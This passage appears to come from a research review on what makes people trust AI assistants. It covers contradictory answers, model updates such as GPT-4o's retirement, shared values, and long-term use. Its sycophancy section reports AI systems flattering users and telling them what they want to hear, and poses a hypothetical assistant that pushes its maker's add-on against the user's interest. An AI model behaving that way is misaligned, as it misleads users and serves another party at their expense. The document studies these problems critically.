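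The contradictions occurred naturally in 3 of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers, and in none of the 12 it wrote for correct ones. With so few cases, the particular questions could account for much of the difference. One reply said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Another said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs.

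In these cases, the contradiction gave readers the evidence for the right answer. Participants who disagreed with Theta may have trusted it less, or they may have trusted its figures and done the division themselves. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

A follow-up experiment partly did so by adding contradictions to correct answers as well. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 604 people the same kind of task. Each participant saw two correct and two wrong replies that contained a contradiction, and two of each that didn't. One correct reply, for example, said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving there was completely banned.

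Participants agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its reply was consistent and 62% of the time when it was not. Whether Theta was right made no reliable difference. If anything, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

The second experiment is better evidence that contradictions reduce reliance, since the researchers varied them on purpose. It also shows that this reduction isn't always useful, because a contradiction in a correct answer can make people less likely to accept it. Contradictions help users only if they are more common in wrong answers than in right ones, and the first experiment offers only slight evidence that they are. If they were equally likely in both, all three contradictions would still have been in wrong answers about one time in nine.

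Even if the pattern is real, the benefit is modest. Suppose a quarter of wrong answers contain a contradiction, and each contradiction lowers reliance by 14 to 23 percentage points, as in the two experiments. Users would then avoid accepting about three to six of every 100 wrong answers because of contradictions. The number would be lower for long or technical answers, because readers would miss more of the contradictions. Kim and colleagues used replies of under 180 words that needed no special knowledge, whereas a bookkeeper reading three pages on tax relief may not notice that page three conflicts with page one.

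How people think of a language model may affect how alert they are to contradictions. Before the task, some of Chen and colleagues' participants watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos did not significantly change reliance overall. But people who had seen the "machines" video agreed with consistent replies 87% of the time and with contradictory ones only 57% of the time. Knowing roughly how a model produces text may lead people to see a contradiction as a fault rather than a minor slip.

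Both experiments measured reliance on individual answers, so they don't show whether a person who has caught several contradictions over a month comes to trust the system less in general.

### Seeing several answers at once

Variation between a model's answers may contain useful information for users. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) reports a study that showed this variation to 19 people, nearly all of them graduate students. Each person considered one question with the help of a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers, and another ten with similar passages highlighted in the same colour, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers asked them to imagine that they had put the question to the model on ten separate occasions.

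The number of answers had no significant effect on trust, mental workload or how human the model seemed. With so few participants, the study could have missed a fairly large effect. The participants also had four different questions between them, and opposite reactions to different questions could have cancelled out.

The interviews suggest that contradictory answers weakened some participants' trust. Five participants had a logic puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother, and GPT-4 kept changing its answer. One said that a single answer would have made them more inclined to trust it, but conflicting ones suggested "it has no idea what it's talking about". Another said they could not predict what the system would do next time.

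Participants who asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn saw explanations that differed in structure and emphasis but reached the same conclusion. Some said these differences did not lower their trust, and one would not even have checked the answer on Google. Among those asking for advice on work-life balance, one liked having more suggestions to choose from and thought a person asked ten times would also give varying answers. Another was bothered that the suggestions conflicted.

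Trust therefore seems to fall when a model keeps changing its answer to a question that has only one right answer. Differences in wording or supporting detail matter less, and people may welcome a range of views on matters of opinion. These reactions are reasonable, because if the bookkeeper gets two different depreciation figures for the same van, at least one must be wrong, but two suggestions for chasing late payers could both be good.

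One exception was a participant who asked who invented the light bulb and thought the differing answers made the model look more knowledgeable, because they brought up more facts, "whether some of the facts are true or not". Someone who cannot check the answers can take their variety as a sign of broad knowledge.

Agreement among a model's replies can also be misleading. Swoopes and colleagues asked what would happen if a model gave the wrong answer more often than the right one, and their own puzzle is an example. The correct answer is Clarissa, who is the youngest in her family and has a brother, but eight of the ten replies in one set shown to participants began by naming Keira, who is the oldest in hers. Two of those eight went on to say that Clarissa was the one with an elder brother, so a careful reader could have learned more from the contradictions within the replies than from counting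 them.

Showing several answers is most useful when the model's errors vary but its correct answers stay the same. Users also have to read them all, and someone who turned to an assistant to save time may look only at the first.

### When the model itself changes

An update can disrupt every kind of consistency at once, even if it makes the system more accurate. Suppose an update raises program A's accuracy from 95% to 97%. The program now handles foreign currencies perfectly but gets 30 credit notes wrong. The bookkeeper, who caught every error before the update, still checks only the 50 foreign invoices, as experience has taught her to. She misses all 30 errors, and finding nothing wrong in the invoices she checks may even raise her trust.

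Updates can also change how a system behaves towards its users. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and kept as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

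Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. These figures include the 6% that did both. Some users had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around them. One compared using the replacement to "meeting a new person".

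Many posts objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% also appealed to users' rights, compared with 15% of the others. The share was 52% among posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", but only 31 posts used it. Lai treats this as an association, since people who were already angry may have been more likely to use both kinds of language.

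A longer study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), found a similar mixture of motives. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Roughly 22,900 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. The most common reasons are listed below, and a post could count towards two of them.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
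|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of the responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public and ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

The dispute was about more than one replacement. Wu notes that OpenAI had reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. In September 2025, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. A user could therefore see the assistant's character change even when OpenAI had not announced a new version. Developers can avoid some of this by using dated versions that stay fixed, but OpenAI had not issued one matching GPT-4o's later form in ChatGPT.

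The evidence that GPT-4o's users lost an emotional attachment is clearer than the evidence that they lost trust or a useful tool. In Lai's sample, 309 posts expressed attachment without practical dependence, and 99 expressed the reverse. But nearly half of the posts about practical dependence also described an emotional bond.

Some users thought the new model was worse at its job. In one comment collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of reactions in Japanese and English, a user complained that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. Such complaints show that people perceived a loss of quality, but they are poor evidence of how well the models performed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the common complaint that GPT-4o's successors were cold, and concluded that the change was not in empathy. Users may have been reacting to a change of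 tone or to the loss of something familiar.

Lost trust is the hardest of the three to establish. Wu's largest category, at 37%, combines trust with emotional support, a feeling of safety and continuity, so it doesn't measure trust alone. Most of these users also seem to have kept trusting GPT-4o, which is partly why they wanted it back. They criticised OpenAI instead. Wu's most common topic, at 15% of all interpretable posts, was how the company had responded and whether users could trust it. One user told OpenAI's chief executive that removing the model was a "really great way to lose our trust forever".

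None of these studies measured the same people's trust before and after the change. They also counted posts rather than people, so a few very active users could have written many of them. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, at a time when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Anyone who preferred GPT-5, or who stopped using ChatGPT, had little reason to post under #keep4o.

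People with no emotional bond to a system can also find changes to it disruptive, as logistics planners did when their software kept changing. If the maker of the bookkeeper's assistant replaced its model, she would no longer know which of its answers to check, even though she would probably not grieve for it.

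## Value alignment: when people believe a system shares their aims

Few people can check whether a nuclear regulator does its job well, but many have a view on whether it cares more about safety or cheap electricity. In 1995 Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich proposed that people trust those who seem to share the values that matter in a particular situation, which they called salient value similarity. A patient may want a surgeon who agrees with them about how much risk is acceptable, but not care how the surgeon votes.

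In Earle and Cvetkovich's questionnaire, respondents say whether the other party shares their values and goals, supports their views, thinks as they do and acts as they would. The last of these suggests why similarity might produce trust. If someone would do what you would do in their place, you can leave a decision to them without foreseeing every case.

### Trust in motives and confidence in performance

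In *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model*, Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003) describe two routes to cooperation, in a theory later called the trust-confidence-cooperation model. Cooperation here includes following advice or accepting a source of electromagnetic fields in the neighbourhood. Shared values lead to what they call trust, and good past performance leads to what they call confidence. Their "trust" is narrower than a general willingness to be vulnerable. In *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) use clearer names, "trust in motives" for the first and "trust in competence" for the second.

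Earle and Siegrist (2008) explain in *On the Relation Between Trust and Fairness in Environmental Risk Management* that values define a relationship first and then shape how people judge performance within it. They give the example of research on gun ownership, where researchers on each side remain unconvinced by the other side's evidence. Similarly, people who trust an adviser's motives may be more forgiving of a bad result.

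Earle and Siegrist tested a related prediction by mailing residents of Washington State and German-speaking Switzerland questionnaires that described official decisions about environmental risks. The descriptions varied in whether the procedure was fair and whether the resulting policy was cautious. When the issue mattered morally to the American respondents, their trust depended on the policy, and a fair procedure made no difference. When the issue had little moral importance, fair procedures raised trust moderately and the policy had no effect. The main findings were the same in Switzerland. Procedures count as performance in the model, so these results support the idea that strongly held values can override other evidence, though they don't show that people would ignore plain incompetence.

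The surveys found strong links between shared values and trust. Twyman and colleagues cite two studies by Earle and Cvetkovich in which perceived value similarity correlated at 0.66 and 0.68 with trust in an agency that managed nuclear waste. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, found that a model based on shared values was a very good fit for Zürich students' views of pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. In the 2003 test, which used a random sample of 1,313 Swiss citizens, both trust and confidence were related to willingness to accept electromagnetic fields.

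In the Swiss study, past performance was unexpectedly only weakly linked with confidence, while trust in motives was directly linked with it. The researchers suggested that people knew too little about electromagnetic fields to judge performance, so they judged motives instead. A later survey partly supported this explanation, since past performance was more closely linked with confidence when respondents knew the risk well. A bookkeeper who can't tell a right tax answer from a wrong one might similarly judge her assistant's competence by whose side it seems to be on.

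As with the workplace surveys, existing trust may have influenced people's answers. In the review *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) concluded that most studies in the field were surveys that provide little evidence about causes.

### Values against accuracy

Twyman and colleagues varied both the source of advice and its accuracy. They asked 152 students to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding and mining. For each activity, participants saw one figure from a government adviser and another from a consumer organisation. One adviser's figures were typically about 5% away from the true risk and the other's about 20% away. Participants learned the true risk for the first 16 activities, then judged another 16 without this feedback.

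Each adviser came with a photograph and their responses to five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". The responses either all matched the participant's own or were all the opposite. Only one of the two advisers, either the accurate one or the inaccurate one, shared the participant's values.

The researchers measured relative trust in the more accurate adviser on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means equal trust. Averaged across participants' stated trust and their actual use of the advice, the score was about 0.58. Calculated from the published statistics, the score was roughly 0.61 when the more accurate adviser shared the participant's values and 0.54 when the less accurate one did. Both accuracy and values mattered, but people still leaned slightly towards the more accurate adviser even when that adviser disagreed with them about everything.

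The experiment may understate how much shared values matter elsewhere. The theory holds that only relevant values count, and views about money have little to do with the dangers of hang-gliding. The experiment also told participants exactly how wrong each adviser had been, which people seldom find out in ordinary life. Perceived value similarity correlated with stated trust at only 0.25 to 0.30, less than half the figures from the nuclear-waste surveys.

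Twyman and colleagues found no sign that people excused poor performance by an adviser who shared their values, but their design could hardly have detected such leniency. Every participant compared an accurate adviser with an inaccurate one, so leniency towards an inaccurate but like-minded adviser would have looked the same as a simple preference for like-minded advisers.

### Early experiments with machines

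Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, asked 89 people to imagine rescuing a hostage with the help of five AI agents. A questionnaire first ranked ten values, such as security, tradition and achievement, by their importance to each participant. One agent then promoted the participant's top two values, another the next two, and so on down to the bottom two.

The agents were scripted chatbots. Each reported the same traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, then added advice that expressed its two values. An agent promoting security and self-direction, for instance, advised handing the kidnapper to the police but left the choice of equipment to the participant. After each agent's advice, participants rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

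Participants placed more trust in agents that seemed more similar to them. The rank correlation between similarity and trust was 0.46, and similarity ratings accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. More than 72% of participants chose to enter the building with the agent they had rated highest on similarity and trust. Of the 55 who explained their choice, 42% mentioned shared values. One expected an agent who "thinks the same way as me" to support their decisions.

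But participants rated the agent with their third- and fourth-ranked values as more similar to them than the agent with their top two, the reverse of what was planned. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore ignored the intended order and analysed only the similarity ratings, so the result is a correlation and doesn't show that similarity caused trust.

The researchers suspected that the setting partly explained the result. Someone who generally cares most about self-direction and universal justice may care most about security when entering a building with a kidnapper inside. This fits the "salient" part of the theory quite well, and it means a designer can't match an AI to its users with a single list of their values. Participants may also have read different values into some of the advice than the researchers intended.

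Ryosuke Yokoi and colleagues controlled the match more directly by having the AI make the same choice as the participant or a different one. In Yokoi and Nakayachi (2018), *The effects of shared policy of medical treatment on trust*, 165 people imagined receiving medical care from an AI or a human. Participants trusted either one more when it shared their treatment policy, but trusted the AI less overall. A second study with 139 people mostly reproduced these results. Yokoi, Eguchi and colleagues later asked 415 people to imagine that a doctor or an AI had prescribed their medicine. Participants trusted the AI less than the doctor, even when the AI had learned which treatment they wanted and suggested it.

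Yokoi's doctoral thesis on what determines trust in self-driving cars, *自動運転車に対する信頼の規定因の検討*, brings together six experiments on moral choices, three of which appeared in Yokoi and Nakayachi (2020), *Trust in Autonomous Cars*. Participants said what a machine should do in a dilemma, read that it had done the same or the opposite, and answered three questions about trust.

| Participants | Dilemma | Did agreement raise trust? |
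|---|---|---|
| 128 students | A car hits five people or swerves into one | Yes |
| 71 students | A car hits five people or swerves into a woman and a baby | No clear effect |
| 196 students | The same | No clear effect |
| 270 students | A car hits two people or swerves into one | Yes |
| 605 graduates | A medical AI treats one patient already in hospital or two who arrive later | Yes |
| 609 graduates | A car hits five people or swerves into a woman and a baby | Yes |

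The largest experiment found an effect, but two smaller ones using the same dilemma did not and may have been too small to detect it. Agreement probably raises trust in these scenarios, but the size of the effect depends on the details.

Participants' own preferences changed with the details too. About 80% wanted the car to sacrifice one person to save five. When swerving would have killed a woman and a baby, about 60% to 80% wanted the car to stay on course and hit the five. Yokoi concluded that matching a car's moral judgements to its users' would be difficult in practice. Yokoi also acknowledges in the thesis that none of the experiments compared agreement with safety or driving accuracy.

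Values are also hard to separate from competence in a dilemma like this. A participant who thinks the car should obviously save five people may see the opposite choice as a malfunction.

### An investment adviser that agrees

Investment decisions provide a clearer test, because an investment either pays off or doesn't. In *The effect of shared investing strategy on trust in artificial intelligence* (Yokoi and Nakayachi, 2019), 100 students said whether they preferred large or small investments, then played ten rounds of an investment game, seeing an AI's recommendation before each decision. The AI recommended the student's preferred strategy in eight rounds for half of the students and in two rounds for the rest. It was right six times out of ten in both groups. The students then said how many of 15 further investments they would leave to the AI, knowing that the results would affect how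 much cash they received.

| Average result | AI usually agreed | AI usually disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.27 | 2.85 |
| Perceived ability, out of 5 | 3.10 | 2.74 |
| Perceived integrity, out of 5 | 3.48 | 3.16 |
| Investments left to the AI, out of 15 | 8.96 | 8.69 |

Yokoi and Nakayachi found no significant effect of the shared strategy on trust when they held perceived ability and integrity constant, although the result was close to significant (p = 0.056). Perceived ability predicted both trust and delegation. For each extra point of it, the odds of leaving an investment to the AI were about a third higher.

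Controlling for perceived ability may have hidden part of the effect of agreement on trust. The AI was equally accurate in both groups, yet participants thought it more able when it usually agreed with them. Judging from the published averages, neither this difference nor the unadjusted difference in trust is likely to be due to chance. If agreement raises trust partly by making an adviser seem more able, controlling for perceived ability removes that part of the effect. On this reading, the experiment supports the claim that shared values influence how people judge performance.

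However, the effect on behaviour was negligible, as both groups delegated about nine investments. Yokoi and Nakayachi suggested that the strategy was only a means, and that every participant shared the AI's goal of earning as much as possible. Previous research on cars had found a larger effect when people and machines shared driving goals.

Accuracy may also have mattered more than agreement. In a preliminary experiment, the AI was right seven times out of ten, and trust and delegation were already so high in both groups that agreement could have added little.

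### Can a tool have values?

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, argues that people judge AI on both morality and performance. A system may be capable but deceptive, or well-meaning but unreliable. The review adopts a distinction between performance trust (whether the system does the job) and moral trust (whether it is ethical and sincere). It cites research on autonomous weapons as an example of moral distrust. Better sensors could make these weapons more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly disapprove of them, largely because the weapons seem less moral.

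How much each kind of trust matters depends on the system. In one study of 20 kinds of AI, cited by Everett and colleagues, performance was a better indicator than morality of overall trust in Google Maps, while the reverse was true for autonomous killer drones. A meta-analysis in their review also found that performance predicted trust in algorithms and automated vehicles better than trust in chatbots and social robots. This fits the weak correlations Yu found for benevolence and integrity.

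Some philosophers object that a tool has no values for anyone to share. They argue that real trust requires a party that can show good will or honour a commitment, so people can rely on an AI, as they rely on a chair, but are mistaken to say they trust it. On this view, someone who says they trust an AI's motives either means the motives of the people who made it or is confused.

Everett and colleagues reply that people may treat machines as though they could be trusted in this sense, even if they can't. In one experiment they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Moral trust requires only that people judge the machine as if it had a conscience.

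The trust-confidence-cooperation model makes the disagreement easier to test. Under this model, people can judge an agent by its values, but an object only by its performance. If people saw an AI purely as an object, its apparent values should affect their trust only through what they reveal about its maker. Mehrotra and colleagues gave participants no reason to think that the five agents had different makers, yet participants trusted some more than others because of a few sentences of advice. Wu also found that many users in the protests over GPT-4o criticised OpenAI while wanting to keep the model. At least some people therefore seem to judge a system separately from its maker.

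Users may still judge both the system and its developers. Some questionnaires on trust in automation include the item "The developers are trustworthy", while others ask whether the system itself is sincere. The bookkeeper who dislikes her assistant's repeated advice to buy an add-on could give a lower rating to either the assistant or its developers. Everett and colleagues also report a worry that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility from developers to their products. That is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't change what users perceive.

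### Moral and medical advice from AI

Language models can express values at length, which gives users much more to agree or disagree with than a pump or an investment game. People's stated trust in such a system can differ from how much it influences them. Everett and colleagues cite a study across several cultures in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. They also cite evidence that an AI's moral advice can persuade people even without good reasons.

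Matching people's expectations also matters in advice about facts. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports an experiment in which participants read health advice from a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The scenarios included eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol and deciding whether to seek emergency care for chest discomfort. All the advice was medically accurate, but only some of it matched what most people expect.

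On average, people rated the credibility of the human nurse at 3.53 out of 5, ChatGPT at 3.21 and the AI nurse at 3.13. The ratings depended more on whether the advice seemed intuitive than on who gave it. Both the intuitive and the counterintuitive advice were accurate, so accuracy can't explain that difference. Doubting a surprising claim is often sensible, but here it could have led someone to ignore good advice about chest pain.

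Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025), in *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, gave language-model agents different values and studied the relationships that formed between them. Because the study included no human users, it can suggest hypotheses about people but can't show that a person would stay with a like-minded assistant.

Samson and Zaleskiewicz's trust game, in which people sent less to an AI described as selfish, provides more direct evidence, but the AI's skill could make little difference in that game. In 2026, Everett and colleagues still listed the "independent—and perhaps even competing—roles" of morality and performance as a subject for future research. It is also unclear whether shared values keep people using a language model after it has made mistakes.

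### Why agreeable answers earn trust

An assistant can seem to share a user's values just by agreeing with them. AI researchers call a model sycophantic when it flatters people or tells them what they want to hear. Everett and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that sycophantic AI tools can worsen people's existing biases, and that users see these tools as more intelligent and more moral. In the investing game, with accuracy fixed at six out of ten, agreement raised perceived ability by 0.36 points and trust by 0.42 points on a five-point scale.

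The game's AI agreed by recommending a strategy, without flattery, and participants could see after every round whether it had been right. Users who can't see the results can check an answer only against their own opinion, which gives an agreeable assistant a large advantage.

Suppose the bookkeeper is right about 70% of yes-or-no tax questions. One assistant always repeats her view, so it is also right 70% of the time. Another forms its own view and is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to hers. The second assistant will agree with her only when both are right or both are wrong, which happens

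(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 62% of the time.

If she counts every answer she agrees with as correct, the flattering assistant appears to be right 100% of the time and the better one only 62%. She and the better assistant disagree on the other 38% of questions; the assistant is right on 24% of all questions and she is right on 14%. She would therefore do better to follow it when they disagree, since it is right in 63% of those cases, but those are the cases that lower her trust in it.

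When two people work independently and reach the same answer, each has more reason to believe it. In the example, the bookkeeper and the better assistant are right 90% of the time when they agree. Agreement from the flattering assistant adds nothing, because it would have agreed with her anyway. An assistant that sees her opinion before answering may do the same, so she would learn more by asking a neutral question before sharing it.

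People may also welcome an AI's agreement for selfish reasons. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people trusted self-driving cars more if the cars protected their passengers rather than pedestrians, and were less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as immoral when they benefited from it. In another experiment, people were more likely to cheat in a dice game if they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. An AI can therefore gain trust by doing what a person wants in the moment, even if this conflicts with the person's stated principles.

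### Seeming aligned and being aligned

Perceived value alignment is a user's belief that a system shares their aims. In AI research, by contrast, a model is aligned if it actually pursues the aims intended for it. Users can mistake a misaligned model for an aligned one, or the reverse.

It also matters whose aims the system shares. If the maker of the bookkeeper's assistant trained it to sell the add-on, and it recommends the add-on when she has no use for it, the assistant is aligned with its maker but not with her. It could also serve her interests while seeming to oppose her, for instance by telling her that she can't deduct a holiday as a business trip. She might trust it less after that answer, though it could have saved her a fine.

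Statements of values are weak evidence of whether a machine shares a person's aims, because a machine can produce them so easily. Five short answers were enough to raise trust in Twyman and colleagues' human advisers, and a few scripted lines affected ratings of the hostage-rescue agents. A language model can write that it cares about a small firm's finances whether or not its training has made it act that way.

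The bookkeeper would learn more from cases where pleasing her and helping her conflict. She could confidently propose a deduction she knows the law forbids, or ask whether a cheaper rival product would do the same job as the add-on. An assistant that corrected her on the deduction might still steer her away from the rival, because its maker loses nothing when the assistant is honest about tax law.

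## Long use, failure and repair

Research on couples produced the best-known theory of how trust grows over years. In 1985 the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna proposed that trust between partners rests at first on predictability, later on dependability and finally on faith. Someone in a new relationship notices that their partner turns up on time and calls as promised. After enough of this, they decide that their partner is a dependable person. Faith extends trust to situations the couple has never faced, such as a serious illness, where past behaviour is little guide.

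Bonnie Muir later applied this sequence to machines. According to *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), trust in Muir's version builds step by step through repeated competence, and failures take it away.

The evidence doesn't support a fixed order like this one for software, in which consistency would matter most to new users and beliefs about the system's aims would matter more to experienced ones. Trust among Muir and Moray's milk-plant operators began with faith, and in a later replication dependability was the best predictor throughout. Beacock and colleagues found that chatbot users were often very enthusiastic at first, which then made them hard to discourage.

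De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most research on AI-assisted decisions covers a single session. The better evidence on how the three perceptions fare over time therefore still comes from workplaces.

### New and established working relationships

Colquitt and Rodell surveyed 202 employees twice about their supervisors. This let them test which ratings from the first survey predicted trust in the second, after controlling for initial trust.

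| First-round rating | Correlation with first-round trust | Correlation with second-round trust | Weight in predicting second-round trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Benevolence | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Integrity | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Trust itself | – | 0.71 | 0.35 |

In the first round, the three qualities predicted trust about equally well. But among employees with the same initial trust and otherwise similar ratings, only benevolence and integrity helped predict later trust in the supervisor.

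Ability still mattered to employees, whose second-round ratings of it correlated at 0.71 with their second-round trust. But their earlier ratings of the supervisor's ability did little to predict whether their trust would rise or fall. Beliefs about character may last better because they affect how people interpret later events. Employees who rated the supervisor's integrity highly in the first round later saw the supervisor's decisions, manners and explanations as fairer, even after accounting for how fair these had seemed before.

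The integrity score again mixes consistency with values. Colquitt and Rodell dropped two questions about fairness and kept four, on whether supervisors stick to their word, behave consistently, have likeable values and follow sound principles. The questions about values and principles matched the common score most closely (loadings of 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match), while the question about consistent behaviour matched it least (0.63). The result therefore probably reflects values more than consistency. However, the consistency question was the only one with negative wording, which can by itself weaken a loading.

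Employees who said their supervisor explained decisions honestly and in good time also trusted the supervisor more in the second round, with a weight of 0.18.

*The path(s) to employee trust in direct supervisor* found three combinations of traits sufficient for high trust, and all three included high ability. The two that left out either benevolence or integrity were sufficient only in established relationships. This suggests that employees in long relationships with a boss can tolerate a lack of either benevolence or integrity, but not incompetence.

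These findings are compatible. High trust may require ability at every stage, while beliefs about character have more influence on whether trust rises or falls. But the second study compared new relationships with old ones, and employees who couldn't stand an uncaring boss may have left before the relationship counted as established.

### Years with an AI planner

*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a study of long-established trust in AI. It draws on interviews with logistics experts, including truck drivers, who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. The freight company DB Schenker supported the research.

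The experts had come to trust the system over the years, even though they could point to its flaws. A known flaw can be fairly harmless. For example, a planner who knows that the software always underestimates loading times at one warehouse can add twenty minutes to its estimates.

Inconsistency and the company's frequent efforts to improve the system did more to disrupt the experts' trust. These changes made the system harder for them to understand and control. An update can leave users checking for the wrong errors, and the updates were so frequent that the experts' knowledge of the system kept going out of date. A developer who fixes a fault every week may therefore make the system more accurate while holding back its users' trust.

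The experts also overrode correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. Suppose the cheapest plan gives one driver the late run to a distant depot four days in a row. A planner might change it for the driver's sake while still trusting the software's arithmetic. The experts thought the system was competent but saw that it didn't account for everything they valued, so they corrected its decisions by hand. Counting overrides would therefore have underestimated their trust.

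The interviews asked people to look back on one system, so they can't show how much each quality contributed to trust. Experts who never came to trust the planner may also have moved to other work before the interviews. Still, the case shows that trust can grow without high consistency or fully shared aims, at least where users can step in.

Kahr's thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, reports controlled experiments, including one in which people planned deliveries with an AI in four sessions over two weeks while its performance changed. People became more tolerant of errors as they got used to an AI. Kahr takes this as a sign that trust can recover, but warns that the recovery may not always be appropriate. It is hard to tell whether a user has learned to work around errors or has stopped minding them.

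### Language models over weeks and months

Studies that follow users of language models are recent and mostly small. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over six months.

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 36 | 23 |
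| Perceived reliability of AI (1 to 8) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Perceived safety of data (1 to 8) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Used AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |

Participants seem to have come to see AI as more dependable while growing more doubtful about what happened to their data. If so, familiarity can increase people's trust in a tool's work but reduce their trust in how its maker handles what they type into it.

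The changes are uncertain, however. Some people dropped out and others joined, so each round covers a different group, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests. A rough calculation that treats the rounds as separate samples puts the rise in reliability between the first and third rounds near the threshold of statistical significance. The fall in data safety could well be due to chance.

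Greater faith in AI's reliability didn't mean that people could judge its answers. On the hardest of four maths problems, only 48% of people answered correctly, while confidence that the solution was correct was about 35 percentage points higher.

Trust in AI companions, which people use for conversation and company, may depend on different qualities. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 American users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai. They then had some of them talk once a week to a chatbot with no designed personality. The number taking part fell from 110 in the first week to 95, 91 and finally 84.

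People who thought the chatbot had more agency, meaning a capacity to think, plan and act, tended to feel more like they were with a friend. Those who felt this way engaged with it more, and those who engaged more became more attached to and dependent on it. This pattern held in all four weeks. Perceived intelligence, which is closer to competence, predicted attachment in the first survey but not consistently over the four weeks.

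Someone can be attached to a chatbot and miss its company without trusting its advice. Still, the study suggests that competence may matter less over time when people want company rather than answers. It also found that people's opinions of their own companion carried over to the new chatbot, and that their responses to the two became more alike from the third week. People's experience with one system may therefore affect how much they trust the next.

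Shah, Lalwani and Salam (2026), in *GROW*, tested an AI coach that helped students set goals and follow up on them. The test lasted only a week, and 30 of the 35 students recruited completed it. In their written answers, students connected trust with the coach's memory. One was pleased that it remembered their midterm exams and asked how they were coping. Others found it robotic and complained that it repeated itself or "did not adapt".

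For these students, consistency meant that the coach kept track of what they had said. This is closer to keeping one's word than to giving identical answers, because the coach had agreed to follow up on a goal and then did so. A coach that gave the same encouragement every day would have been perfectly predictable, but the unhappy students disliked something close to that.

None of these studies measured competence, consistency and value alignment together and then tested which best predicted later trust. Colquitt and Rodell's comparison has no equivalent yet for language models.

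### Why one breach can outweigh many successes

Any system in use for years will fail at something, and the damage to trust depends partly on what people infer from the failure. *Competence- and Integrity-Based Trust in Interorganizational Relationships* (Connelly, Crook and colleagues, 2018) draws on psychological research into how people interpret single events. People assume that only an able person can do something difficult but that even able people have bad days, so they treat one success as stronger evidence about ability than one failure. The reverse is true of honesty. People assume that dishonest people behave honestly much of the time but that honest people don't steal, so they treat one theft as stronger evidence than one honest act.

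Some invented figures show why this can be reasonable. Suppose the bookkeeper thinks a new accountant has an 80% chance of being competent and an 80% chance of being honest. A competent accountant succeeds at a difficult job 60% of the time, and an incompetent one 5% of the time. Each year, an honest accountant has a 0.1% chance of taking a client's money (perhaps in desperation), and a dishonest one has a 10% chance.

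| What she learns | Her belief before | Her belief after |
|---|---|---|
| He succeeds at the difficult job | 80% likely to be able | 98% |
| He fails at the difficult job | 80% likely to be able | 63% |
| He takes no money for a year | 80% likely to be honest | 82% |
| He takes money once | 80% likely to be honest | 4% |

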